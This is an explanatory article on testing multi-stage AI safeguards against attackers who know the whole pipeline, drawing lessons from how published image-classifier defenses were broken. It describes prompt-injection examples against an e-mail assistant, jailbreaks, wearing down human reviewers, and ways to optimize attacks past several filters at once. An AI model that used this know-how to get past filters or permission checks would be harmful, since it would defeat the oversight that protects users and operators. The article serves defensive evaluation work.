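# Evaluating multi-stage AI defenses against attackers who know the whole pipeline

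## What a multi-stage defense is and what an adaptive attacker does

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text and generates more of it. Companies build chatbots, search tools and office software on these models. Developers train the models to decline certain requests, but the training is imperfect and people find ways around it. Many developers therefore add filters on the model's input and output and, if the model can take actions, code that decides which actions may run. A pipeline is the model together with every check that can block or change its input, output or actions. Each component, including the model, is a stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), researchers increasingly study such systems and companies increasingly deploy them.

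Blocking a stranger who tries a trick copied from the internet is a weak test of a pipeline. It is much harder to block an attacker who knows every stage and keeps reworking the attack to get past all of them together.

Safety engineers call the underlying idea defense in depth, and it is older than language models. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) finds versions of it in nuclear reactors, chemical plants, biosecurity and aviation. The aviation version is called the Swiss cheese model because every layer of protection has holes, like a slice of cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. The rule in all these fields is not to rely on a single layer, however strong. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define the layers as "independent safeguards", so that when one fails others remain. Engineers in the older fields worry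 mostly about faults and mistakes, which are not aimed at weak spots, while the checks around a language model face people who deliberately look for them.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two problems that these defenses try to solve. One is jailbreaking, in which the user works against the intentions of the model's developer. For example, if a museum's quiz chatbot is instructed to withhold the answers until the end, a visitor who gets it to reveal one early has jailbroken it.

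In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in material that the model will read. In one test case from *MIPIAD* (2026), a user asks for a summary of an e-mail that contains a command to reply to an outside address. The model has done its job if it ignores the command and still summarises the e-mail correctly. The attack is possible because an agent of this kind takes in instructions and data through one channel (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, 2026).

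Injection matters more once a model can act. For example, a small company might have an office assistant that reads and answers its e-mail and can send messages and issue refunds. Anyone who knows the company's e-mail address can send text that the model will read. An attacker could plant a command to refund an order that nobody placed, or to send a copy of another customer's invoice.

### The stages in order

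An e-mail to this assistant first goes through the rule layer, a set of hand-written, deterministic rules such as text patterns and blocklists. In the design that *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the input layer removes stray characters, makes the case uniform and corrects obvious typos. Filters written in Python reject requests that contain characteristic attack patterns. A message that fails one check is rejected without going on to the next. Rules take little compute and are predictable, but they catch only the kinds of attack their author anticipated.

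The input classifier comes next. It is a separate trained model that scores how harmful the message looks, usually from 0 to 1, and the pipeline rejects any message that scores above a threshold the developer picks. Models that do this job on inputs or outputs are called guard classifiers, and they tend to be small. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) allowed only guard classifiers smaller than the model being protected, and they expect most practical deployments to do the same to keep delay and cost down.

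The message then reaches the guarded model, which counts as a stage because its training may lead it to refuse. If it does not refuse, it produces a reply or, for the office assistant, a proposed action such as sending a message or refunding an order.

An output classifier scores the model's reply. Some designs show it only the reply, and others show it the whole exchange. McKenzie and colleagues chose to show only the reply, reasoning that wording that gets past the input classifier might also get past a second classifier that reads it. Bengio and colleagues rate filters in general as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but note that filters require extra computation and remain vulnerable to some attacks.

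For an assistant that acts, the permission check may matter more than any of these. It is ordinary deterministic code that decides whether a proposed action may run. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, places such a check directly before the tool runs and describes it as the last boundary before side effects; inspection afterwards can only contain the damage and collect evidence. Aljumaily and colleagues design their version assuming that the model may already be under the attacker's control, and their strictest check ties each action to the task the user set. In the office assistant, the check might allow a refund only to the customer who placed the order, and only up to the price paid. An output classifier trained to spot dangerous text could easily pass a polite message with an invoice attached. That message is harmful because of who receives it, and code can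 check the recipient against a list.

Human review comes last, usually for the highest-stakes actions. People are slow and they tire, and Bengio and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's proposal more than it deserves. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer starts out catching 90% of the requests that break the rules, and each earlier attempt or request for approval multiplies that rate by 0.93. After ten of them the reviewer catches about 44%, and a workload of harmless requests lowers the rate further. These numbers are assumptions, not measurements of real reviewers, but they illustrate how an attacker can weaken this stage just by asking repeatedly.

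### The pipeline as a function

McKenzie and colleagues write a pipeline as a wrapper around a model, with one classifier in front and one behind. Adding a rule layer to their formula gives:

P(q) = m(q), if R(q) = 1 and f(q) < s and g(m(q)) < t

P(q) = a refusal, otherwise

Here q is the full input text, including any e-mail the assistant has opened, and m(q) is the guarded model's output. R(q) equals 1 when the rule layer admits the text. The input classifier's score is f(q), with threshold s, and the output classifier's score is g(m(q)), with threshold t. For an assistant that takes actions, m(q) is a proposed action. The permission check must also allow that action, and a person must approve it where the company requires review.

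All the conditions must hold, so a single failure is enough to turn the answer into a refusal. They also all depend on the same q, so the attacker needs one text that passes the rules, scores low on the input classifier, gets the model to do what the attacker wants, and leads to an answer that scores low on the output classifier. These requirements can conflict. A disguise that defeats a blocklist may confuse the model, or make the text odd enough to raise the input classifier's score. A plain request may work on the model but produce a reply so plain that the output classifier blocks it. An attacker who has found separate texts that beat the rules, the input classifier and the model does not yet have an attack on the pipeline.

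An attack can pass every stage and still fail. McKenzie and colleagues judge the answer against q₀, the attacker's original request, rather than the reworded q. They count only answers that their grader, the model that decides whether an attack achieved its goal, scores as maximally harmful. Otherwise, an attacker could succeed by making the request so mild that nothing in it was worth blocking.

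Each stage lets through a set of texts, and another set contains the texts that would get the attacker what they want. Working attacks are the texts that belong to all of these sets, so their number cannot exceed the size of the smallest set. This is the mathematical appeal of adding stages, but an attacker needs to find only one working attack.

Legitimate requests must also pass every stage. The false refusal rate is the share of them that the pipeline fails to serve, and adding filters can only raise it. Three filters that each stop 2% of legitimate requests may together stop as much as 6%. A robustness figure means little without the false refusal rate, since a pipeline that refuses everything is perfectly secure. McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds so that every pipeline they compared refused 15% of harmless queries. They call this rate impractically high for most applications,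 and it made their test easier for the defender.

### Static, adaptive and pipeline-aware attacks

A static attack is created before the defense exists or chosen without regard to it. Most public collections of jailbreaks are static. An adaptive attack is designed and optimized against the specific defense being tested. An adaptive attack is pipeline-aware if its author knows how the stages fit together and aims to get past all of them together.

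An adaptive attacker starts by studying the defense. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how its attackers did this for thirteen published defenses for image classifiers. They read each paper, then its source code, for reasons the defense might fail, and built an attack around the most likely of these. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that running well-known attacks at their default settings is no substitute, because researchers tuned those attacks on earlier defenses and they may work badly on a new one.

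*AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a rule-based defense against jailbreaks, shows how much the choice of attacker limits what can be claimed for a defense. It distinguishes three attackers: one who does not know there is a defense, one who knows there is a defense but not which rule it uses, and one who knows the rule and can optimize against the whole defended system. The experiments use fixed attacks, so they test the defense only against the first attacker, and the paper explicitly makes no claim about the third. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to an attacker unaware of the defense as the bare minimum, and as no indication of how well the defense will hold up later.

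After the reading, the attacker searches by trying a text, observing the result, keeping what worked better and trying again. This requires a search signal, which is anything observable that distinguishes a better attempt from a worse one. The most informative signal is a gradient, which shows how much and in which direction a tiny change in each part of the input would move a neural network's score. An attacker with white-box access has the network's internal numbers and can calculate the gradient, because the network computes its score by smooth arithmetic. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs, which may or may not include scores.

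A hard yes-or-no rule has no useful gradient, even for an attacker who can read its code. Its output R(q) is 0 for a blocked text and stays at 0 through small edits until one edit flips it to 1. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the attacker can't tell from R(q) or its slope whether the last edit came closer. This hampers gradient-based search but doesn't shrink the set of texts that the rule admits.

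Evaluators usually summarize a test by its attack success rate, the share of attack goals achieved under a stated number of attempts and a stated success criterion. The number of attempts can greatly affect the rate. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), one attack on an undefended model (one without any added stages) had a success rate of 51.67% when every attempt was counted separately and 100% when the attacker could use the full allowance of queries.

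### Why testers assume that the attacker knows the design

The assumption that attackers know the whole pipeline comes from cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that many commanders could use over a long period. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. Kerckhoffs used "the system" to mean the tables, code books and devices. The key stayed secret, and the correspondents could change it whenever they liked. He reasoned that even if clerks are honest, a secret held by too many people is at risk in every engagement that any of them takes part in. He wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

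Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and if nobody can extract it by querying the system. For example, the defender may keep secret the random numbers it draws anew for each input. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can find the vector by comparing the expected output with the observed one, then subtract it. The office assistant's blocklist is a poor secret by this standard. A patient sender can work out entries by watching which e-mails get an answer, and the company cannot quickly replace the list with an equally good one.

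Testing a defense against an attacker who has the source code is useful even though real attackers seldom have it. A defense that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands an ignorant one, as Carlini and colleagues note, but the reverse does not follow. Attackers can also learn about a defense by using it. McKenzie and colleagues report that users of the programming interface to Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, could infer which stage had blocked a query. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a compelling test should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm and send it queries. Nasr and colleagues also give the attacker ample computing power, because they want to learn whether a defense works at all, not how much trouble it causes attackers. Such a test is harsher than most real attacks, so a company that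 wants to forecast next month's losses to casual fraudsters will learn little from it.

### A multiplication to check

Suppose the company tests the office assistant's filters one at a time on a fixed set of 1,000 attack e-mails (the figures are invented). The rule layer lets through 20% of them and the input classifier lets through 10%. The output classifier, tested on the undefended model's responses to the same e-mails, lets through 15%. The company multiplies these rates (0.20 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.003) and expects 0.3% of attacks, or three of the 1,000 e-mails, to get past all three filters. This estimate leaves out the model's own refusals, the permission check and the reviewer, which could reduce it further.

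Nobody has sent an e-mail through all three filters together, though the pipeline looks strong and a manager might well approve it. Whether 0.3% is the right figure depends on the filters and on whoever writes the next e-mail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) also questions whether the layers in layered AI safety generally fail independently or share their failures.

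## How published defenses for image classifiers were broken

The company's estimate of 0.3% for its office assistant rests on fixed attacks and separate filters. For years, researchers published similar estimates for defenses of image classifiers, which are programs that assign a label to a picture. Other researchers then attacked those defenses with full knowledge of how they worked, so several dozen defenses now have both an optimistic number and a later, lower one.

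### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. A person still sees a truck, but the classifier answers "frog". If x is the original picture, y its correct label and f the classifier, the attacker looks for a picture x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the largest change the rules of the test allow. Researchers measure the change in several ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two pictures. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, a common ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets every pixel move by about 3% of its range.

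To find x′, the attacker chooses an objective, a number that should improve as the classifier comes closer to an error. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker repeatedly adjusts all the pixels along the gradient of that number and moves the picture back inside the limit if it has gone outside. Other attacks look for the smallest change that works by minimizing ‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′), where ℓ is low when the classifier errs and c sets the balance between the two terms. Results are therefore either the accuracy that remains at a fixed ε, called robust accuracy, or the average distance the attacker needed. Most of the experiments use MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) or ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

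### Ten detectors

Labelling adversarial examples correctly proved so hard that some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Such a detector plays roughly the same role for an image classifier as a guard classifier does for a language model. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers. The first does not know the detector exists. The second knows everything about it, including its parameters. The third knows the detector's type and how its designers trained it, but not its parameters, so this attacker has to develop attacks on a separately trained copy.

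Six of the ten defenses did much worse than their designers believed even against the first attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack. One detector, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the examples that two simple attacks produced. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. Another detector's apparent statistical signature of adversarial examples on MNIST came from the border of the picture, which is almost always black in MNIST digits and slightly grey after an attack. The signature did not appear on CIFAR-10.

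No detector held against the fully informed attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. For detectors that are separate networks, Carlini and Wagner folded both stages into one function G, which has the classifier's N labels and one more for "adversarial":

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary labels

G(x)ᵢ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ for the extra label

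Z holds the classifier's raw scores, and D is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the picture. G outputs the extra label whenever the detector flags the picture, so an attack that makes G output a wrong ordinary label has passed both stages. An existing attack program can do this. Against one separately trained detector on MNIST, it worked every time, at an average distance of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the classifier alone.

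Carlini and Wagner tried the same method on another detector, which runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags pictures on which the answers vary. After the attack on G, the detector still caught 60% of the examples, and a tester who stopped there could have wrongly reported a partial success for the defense. Carlini and Wagner traced the problem to the detector's score, which came from probabilities that vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c suited the search. They rewrote the objective to fool many fixed copies of the network at once, each with different parts switched off, and the attack then succeeded 98% of the time. The new attack needed larger changes than any other in the study, about five times the usual distance on CIFAR-10, though people still could not see the changes on that dataset. They call this detector the only one of the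 ten that they did not completely break.

### Combinations of weak defenses

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defenses produces a strong one. They believed nobody had studied this systematically before. They gave the attacker full knowledge and tried three combinations, each on the correctly classified pictures from a random sample of 100.

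The first was feature squeezing, which simplifies a picture by reducing the number of colours and, separately, by smoothing neighbouring pixels. The classifier labels the original and both simplified versions, and the system rejects the picture if the answers differ too much. Colour reduction was meant to erase small changes to many pixels, and smoothing was meant to erase large changes to a few. The designers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy on an even mix of ordinary pictures and examples from two simple attacks. Warren He and colleagues fooled the combined defense on every picture they tested. Colour reduction has no useful gradient, so they left it out when computing gradients and checked each candidate picture against it afterwards.

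On MNIST, attacking the combination took an average distance of 4.76, 23% more than attacking colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 it took less, 0.601 against 0.945. An image that passes the combined check will generally fool the colour-reduced classifier too, so the search against colour reduction alone had evidently missed smaller changes that would have worked. These distances are the smallest that one search found, and a better search can only lower them.

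The second combination had one general classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits, on the theory that no picture could fool them all. The attackers added up the objectives of every network that could vote for the chosen wrong label. They got unanimous wrong answers for every picture, but the altered pictures were 81% farther from the originals than those needed to fool a single classifier.

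For the third, He and colleagues combined three detectors that different teams had designed separately, and rejected a picture if any one of them flagged it. To attack this defense, they used the highest of the three scores and reused the function G. The average distance rose from 0.11 with no detectors to 0.18 with all three, a change that is still invisible.

They also measured how often an example built against one detector fooled another. The rates ranged from 18% to 96% and depended heavily on the direction of transfer. Examples built against two of the detectors fooled the third more than 90% of the time, while examples built against the third fooled the others only about 20% of the time. Someone who tested the three detectors using only examples built against the third would have thought the combination strong. The joint attack did not rely on transfer because it optimized against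 all three at once.

The networks and images were small. The added layers forced the attacker to make changes up to 81% larger, but in this setting even those changes were too small to matter. This was far less protection than independent layers would give, because their protection would multiply.

### Nine defenses and the problem of masked gradients

As PGD and similar attacks became the usual test, defenses appeared that seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defenses in these papers were said to resist a fully informed attacker but had no mathematical proof. Seven of them depended on gradient masking, which deprives the attacker of a useful gradient but does not remove the inputs that fool the classifier.

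Defenses can mask gradients in several ways. Rounding steps and hard yes-or-no rules remove the gradient. Randomness inside the defense makes each gradient a noisy sample, and a very long chain of calculations can shrink the gradient to nothing or make it extremely large. Athalye and colleagues substituted approximate or averaged gradients and attacked the defenses again. The table gives the accuracy that remained. The allowed change to the image differs between rows, so the rows cannot be used to rank the defenses.

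| Defense | What it does | Data | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces pixel values with strings of digits | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses or rebuilds the picture | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Rescales the picture unpredictably | ImageNet | 0% |
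| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects odd distances to neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with a generated near match | MNIST | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on attacks made against an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 15% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on attacks made during training | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

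The last two rows show the defenses that did not mask gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the designers' claims about them.

Thermometer encoding shows how masking misleads an honest tester. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, and most small changes to the pixel leave that string unchanged. The designers built an attack for such strings and reported 50% accuracy against it for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training. Examples made on a different model, without the defended model's gradients, cut the combined defense's accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who knows less should not do better. The new attack reduced the two figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the system weaker. The designers had trained their model against an attack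 that the encoding obstructed.

The researchers who proposed random resizing considered an attack that covered many more of the random choices than any they tested, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. The strongest attack they tested left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, while a later attack that averaged over the random choices reduced it to 0%.

### Thirteen defenses that had mostly faced adaptive attacks

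After this criticism, the share of defense papers that included an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues checked whether the newer tests were good enough. To cover a range of ideas, they chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. Their attacks lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to about that of an undefended model under attack. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defenses confirmed the results.

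Hu and colleagues proposed a detector with two tests, designed so that passing one makes the other harder to pass. The first adds random noise to the image and rejects it if the classifier's output changes much. The second runs an attack on the incoming image and rejects it if the attack needs too many steps to change the label. Adversarial examples near the boundary between two labels tend to fail the noise test, while those far from the boundary pass it but fail the second test.

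The designers did attempt an adaptive attack. Its objective added four terms, one to fool the classifier, one to pass the noise test and two for the step count, with a single adjustable weight among them. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could satisfy all four and suspected that the first term would outweigh the rest. They also noticed that PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard objective and over 32% with another, when the usual difference is a few percentage points. The gap arose because the designers' code for PGD omitted the step that normalizes the gradient, so the attack barely changed the image whenever the classifier was confident. The detector's second check used the same weakened code.

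The successful attack dropped the four-term objective. It first made an adversarial example x′ that the classifier labelled wrongly with high confidence, then looked along the straight line between the original and x′:

x_α = α·x′ + (1 − α)·x, with α between 0 and 1

That line often contains a picture far enough from the boundary to pass the noise test and near enough to pass the step count. The attacker finds it by binary search, moving away from the boundary when the noise test fails and back toward it when the step count fails. This second phase needs only the pass-or-fail result of each check, not a gradient through either. The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the examples. On ImageNet, accuracy fell below 1%.

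**An ensemble with error-correcting codes.** Verma and Swami gave each label a string of binary digits and trained a separate network to predict each digit. The system chooses the label whose string is nearest to the predictions, so it should still be right when a few networks are fooled. They reported 57% accuracy at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. No properly attacked classifier could reach the second figure, because a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same plain grey square, which leaves nothing to classify. Verma and Swami took the drop in accuracy at larger ε as proof that they were not masking gradients, but its failure to reach zero suggested that they were.

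Rounding errors in a chain of logarithms and exponentials at the end of the code ruined the gradient. When the attackers removed those steps and used a more stable objective, accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell below 20%. It fell below 5% when they also targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, ran each search from five different starting points, and counted a success at any step of the search.

**An ensemble trained for diversity.** Pang and colleagues trained several networks to disagree about the wrong labels, hoping that one picture would not fool them all. They used several attacks, but three of these were near-duplicates and ran for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues started from the reported 48% accuracy, at ε = 0.01, and mostly just searched harder:

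| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining pictures | 5% |
| Repeats of that attack | 0% |

The different attack starts with a badly distorted picture that the ensemble already misclassifies and changes it back towards the original. Every tool in the table was already public.

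### The recurring errors

Stopping too early is the simplest mistake in this record, and the diverse ensemble is the clearest case of it. Four others recur.

One mistake is to reuse an attack that broke a different defense. ME-Net, another of the thirteen defenses, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. Its designers tested it with a technique that had worked on similar defenses, but they did not average over the random deletions at each step. Their attack reduced accuracy to 35%, and averaging over 40 random draws reduced it to 15%. Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that, for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defense that stops it. A defense that survives an earlier adaptive attack has therefore passed only a first check.

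Designers also attack one component and leave the others out of the search. One defense used the Fourier transform to compress each picture before classifying it. Its designers made adversarial examples for the bare classifier, passed them through the compression and found that most stopped working. They claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 pixels changed, although changing 25 can be enough to make a person read a different digit. When the attack included the compression, it needed to change a median of only 14.8 pixels, about the same as with no defense. An attack can still focus on one component, as long as the final example is tested against the whole system. In a complicated classifier that combined four scores, Tramèr and colleagues found that only one score mattered, and they brought accuracy below 5% by attacking it.

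A poor attack objective is harder to spot, because the search can optimize it perfectly without finding a picture that fools the defense. One of the thirteen defenses pairs a classifier with a detector for each label. To pass, a picture must satisfy only the detector for the label the classifier gives it. The designers' attack raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong labels, but that score might come from the detector for a different label than the one the classifier gave. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defense to hold, but by aiming at one wrong label at a time, they cut its accuracy from 30% to 11% at a setting that rejected 5% of ordinary pictures.

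Even a sensible objective can misdirect an attack. Many attacks maximize the score of the best wrong label minus the score of the right one. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) showed that the gradient of one term can outweigh the other and push the image in an unhelpful direction. Its attack targeted each term separately before recombining them, and lowered the accuracy of 6 of 17 adversarially trained models by more than two percentage points beyond the best previous single attack. These drops are small compared with the collapses above, but the usual signs of gradient masking do not reveal the problem.

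The last error is mistaking blocked gradients for robustness. Some designers block gradients on purpose. One of the thirteen defenses keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, so its output jumps when the input changes even slightly. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using gradients averaged over 20,000 random points around each picture, which reduced its accuracy to 0.16%.

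### What survived

Adversarial training is the main empirical defense to come through these studies. It puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of pictures, the developer runs an attack such as PGD against the current network, then adjusts the network to label the attacked pictures correctly. In symbols, training looks for the network settings θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

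where δ is the attacker's change and ℓ is the size of the network's error. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The method inherits the weaknesses of the inner attack, as thermometer encoding showed. ME-Net had the same trouble: its adversarially trained version kept 32% under the better attack, while the same network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%.

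Certified defenses instead prove a bound on the effect of an attack. Suppose the correct label's score exceeds the next highest by a margin m, and a proof shows that a change of size ε can shrink that margin by at most L·ε. If L·ε is less than m, no attack within that limit can change the label. Athalye and colleagues left two defenses with provable claims out of their study for this reason. A certificate covers only the images and the type of change in the proof. Without a certificate, an evaluation remains empirical, as Tramèr and colleagues say of their own results, and a better attack may lower the measured robustness.

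Image classifiers have become more robust since 2018, but the problem is far from solved. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed the 186 models on RobustBench, a public ranking that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at the 8/255 limit labels 75.28% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured. It labels 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly, while the best undefended model labels 99.5% correctly. The newest CIFAR-10 entry at this limit is from 2024. AutoAttack runs the same set of attacks on every model, so its scores may overstate the robustness of an unusual defense. It had been run on four of the thirteen defenses above, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely.

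Passing such a test also doesn't mean that a model classifies images the way people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four ImageNet models that keep between 42% and 62% accuracy under AutoAttack at a limit of 4/255. They generated 1,008 pictures on which two of these models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four models matched people about half the time, largely because exactly one of the two models agrees with whichever label a person picks. The comparison is fairer for 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. They matched individual people 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3%.

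Expert attacks may also come to require less human effort. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could break published image defenses on their own. One agent broke 13% of the real defenses and 75% of simplified exercise versions. Another, using a stronger model, broke 21% of the real defenses and 54% of the simplified versions. These March 2025 figures probably understate what current agents can do.

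### How far the lesson carries to language models

The errors are in how people search for attacks, so there is little reason to expect them only with images. The one speech defense among the thirteen is a small test of this. It compared the transcript of part of a recording with the matching part of the full transcript and rejected the recording if the two disagreed. The designers' attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the added noise, a sign that something was wrong with the attack. Tramèr and colleagues wrote a version that succeeded every time, with noise only slightly louder than was needed without the defense. But speech attacks also make small numerical changes, as image attacks do, so this case provides little evidence about text.

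The defenses that survived carry over less well, because they depend on a precise limit ε. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, examined what such a limit leaves out. They attribute the gap between measured and true robustness to three sources of error: the test allows too few kinds of change, its objective does not match the attacker's goal, and its search misses the best attack. They ran 660 tests on each of five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and counted a picture as safe only if the model classified it correctly in every test.

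For the standard version of adversarial training, accuracy was 62.3% under the usual attack. Adding more objectives and attacks made on other models lowered it to 56.5%. Also allowing changes measured by the sum of all pixel differences reduced it to 3.5%, and adding the remaining kinds of change, including small shifts in the position of pixels, reduced it to 0.9%. All the changes were small enough that the pictures looked much the same. The requirement to pass all 660 tests is severe, but an attacker who can choose among methods needs only one to work.

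The first of the three gaps is much wider for language models. Someone attacking the office assistant can rewrite the whole e-mail, translate it or spread the request over several messages, and the new text need not resemble the old one as long as it serves the original goal. These versions don't all lie within a small numerical distance of the original, so a developer can train only on the kinds of rewriting that somebody has thought of, and a certificate for small changes would not cover most of them. Successful attacks are also harder to count than wrong labels, because a grader has to judge whether each attack succeeded.

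An attacker who can change an image without limit can always beat a classifier, if only by erasing the picture, but a pipeline that takes actions can withstand unlimited changes to its input. For example, if the office assistant's permission check on refunds is sound, an attacker cannot get the money sent to the wrong person, however the e-mail is worded.

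## Fixing the system, the attacker's knowledge and the success criterion

Before anyone attacks the office assistant, the company should write down exactly which system the test covers, what the attacker knows and can do, and what counts as a successful attack. Security researchers call the part about the attacker a threat model. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. If the company claims only that the assistant is secure, it can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic, and a critic can claim to have broken the assistant by bribing an employee. An attack that goes beyond the threat model may be useful research, but it doesn't disprove the company's claim.

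The company should fix these definitions before testing, because people who have already seen the results can choose definitions that make the results look better. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), comes with a template that developers can fill in.

### The system under test

The description should list every stage in order, with its rules or threshold, its version, the instructions it receives and the material it can read. It can be hard to tell which version ran. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran 1,119 proposed agent actions through a rule layer and four language models acting as judges. For one judge, Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field in the response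 that named the model.

The switch also made it harder to compare results between collections of test cases. The older version judged 79% of the harmful actions in one collection and 32% in another, so comparing the judge's results on the two would partly have meant comparing two models. Yang had planned to base the main analysis on the version that answered most batches, but dropped the plan because it would have left only 279 of the 560 harmful actions. Yang disclosed the change.

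Versions can differ a great deal. Claude Sonnet 5 let through 95 of the 560 harmful actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 let through 21. Results can also differ when the recorded version is the same. In two runs that both recorded Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, it wrongly flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions in one and 76 in the other. The runs differed in their instructions and in how the judge received the cases, and Yang had only the operator's word for the version used in the earlier run. The company should log the model that actually answered each call, along with the full prompt and settings, because, as Yang notes, an alias in a configuration file doesn't identify the version.

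A test can also give a stage help that it won't have in use. One judge let through 5 of 87 harmful actions when it saw only the action, and none when it also saw a description written by a person, which often named the threat. These numbers are small, but the office assistant's classifiers won't get such descriptions with the e-mails they check.

The company must also decide how to score an action that a stage passes to a human. Yang's judges could answer "review", and one did so for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. That judge missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if a review counts as a catch and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. Changing how reviews were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. Yang reported both counts because he had no data on human reviewers. The office assistant has a reviewer who can make real decisions during the test, so the company can score the final outcome. The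 reviewer should also be handling a normal workload of legitimate requests during the test, because reviewers get tired.

### What the attacker can see

McKenzie and colleagues classify an attacker's access by whether access to a stage is black-box or white-box and by how well the attacker can tell the stages apart. Their black-box attacker sees no scores. The grid below applies both distinctions to the office assistant.

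| | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| **Can query each stage separately** | Tries out wording on a public moderation service that uses the same classifier | Runs a downloaded copy of the classifier |
| **Can query only the whole pipeline, but sees which stage blocked** | Sends e-mails and recognizes each stage's refusals | Sends e-mails and reads every stage's score in a test log |
| **Sees only the final result** | Sends e-mails and gets the same answer to every rejected one | Hardly possible, because the scores show which stage blocked |

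McKenzie and colleagues include the top row, in which the attacker can query the unguarded model directly, because attackers may have that kind of access to a similar pipeline and can carry an attack over from it. An attacker who had that access to the target itself would have no reason to get past the filters. Nasr and colleagues add a level between the two columns, at which the attacker sees output scores but nothing inside the model.

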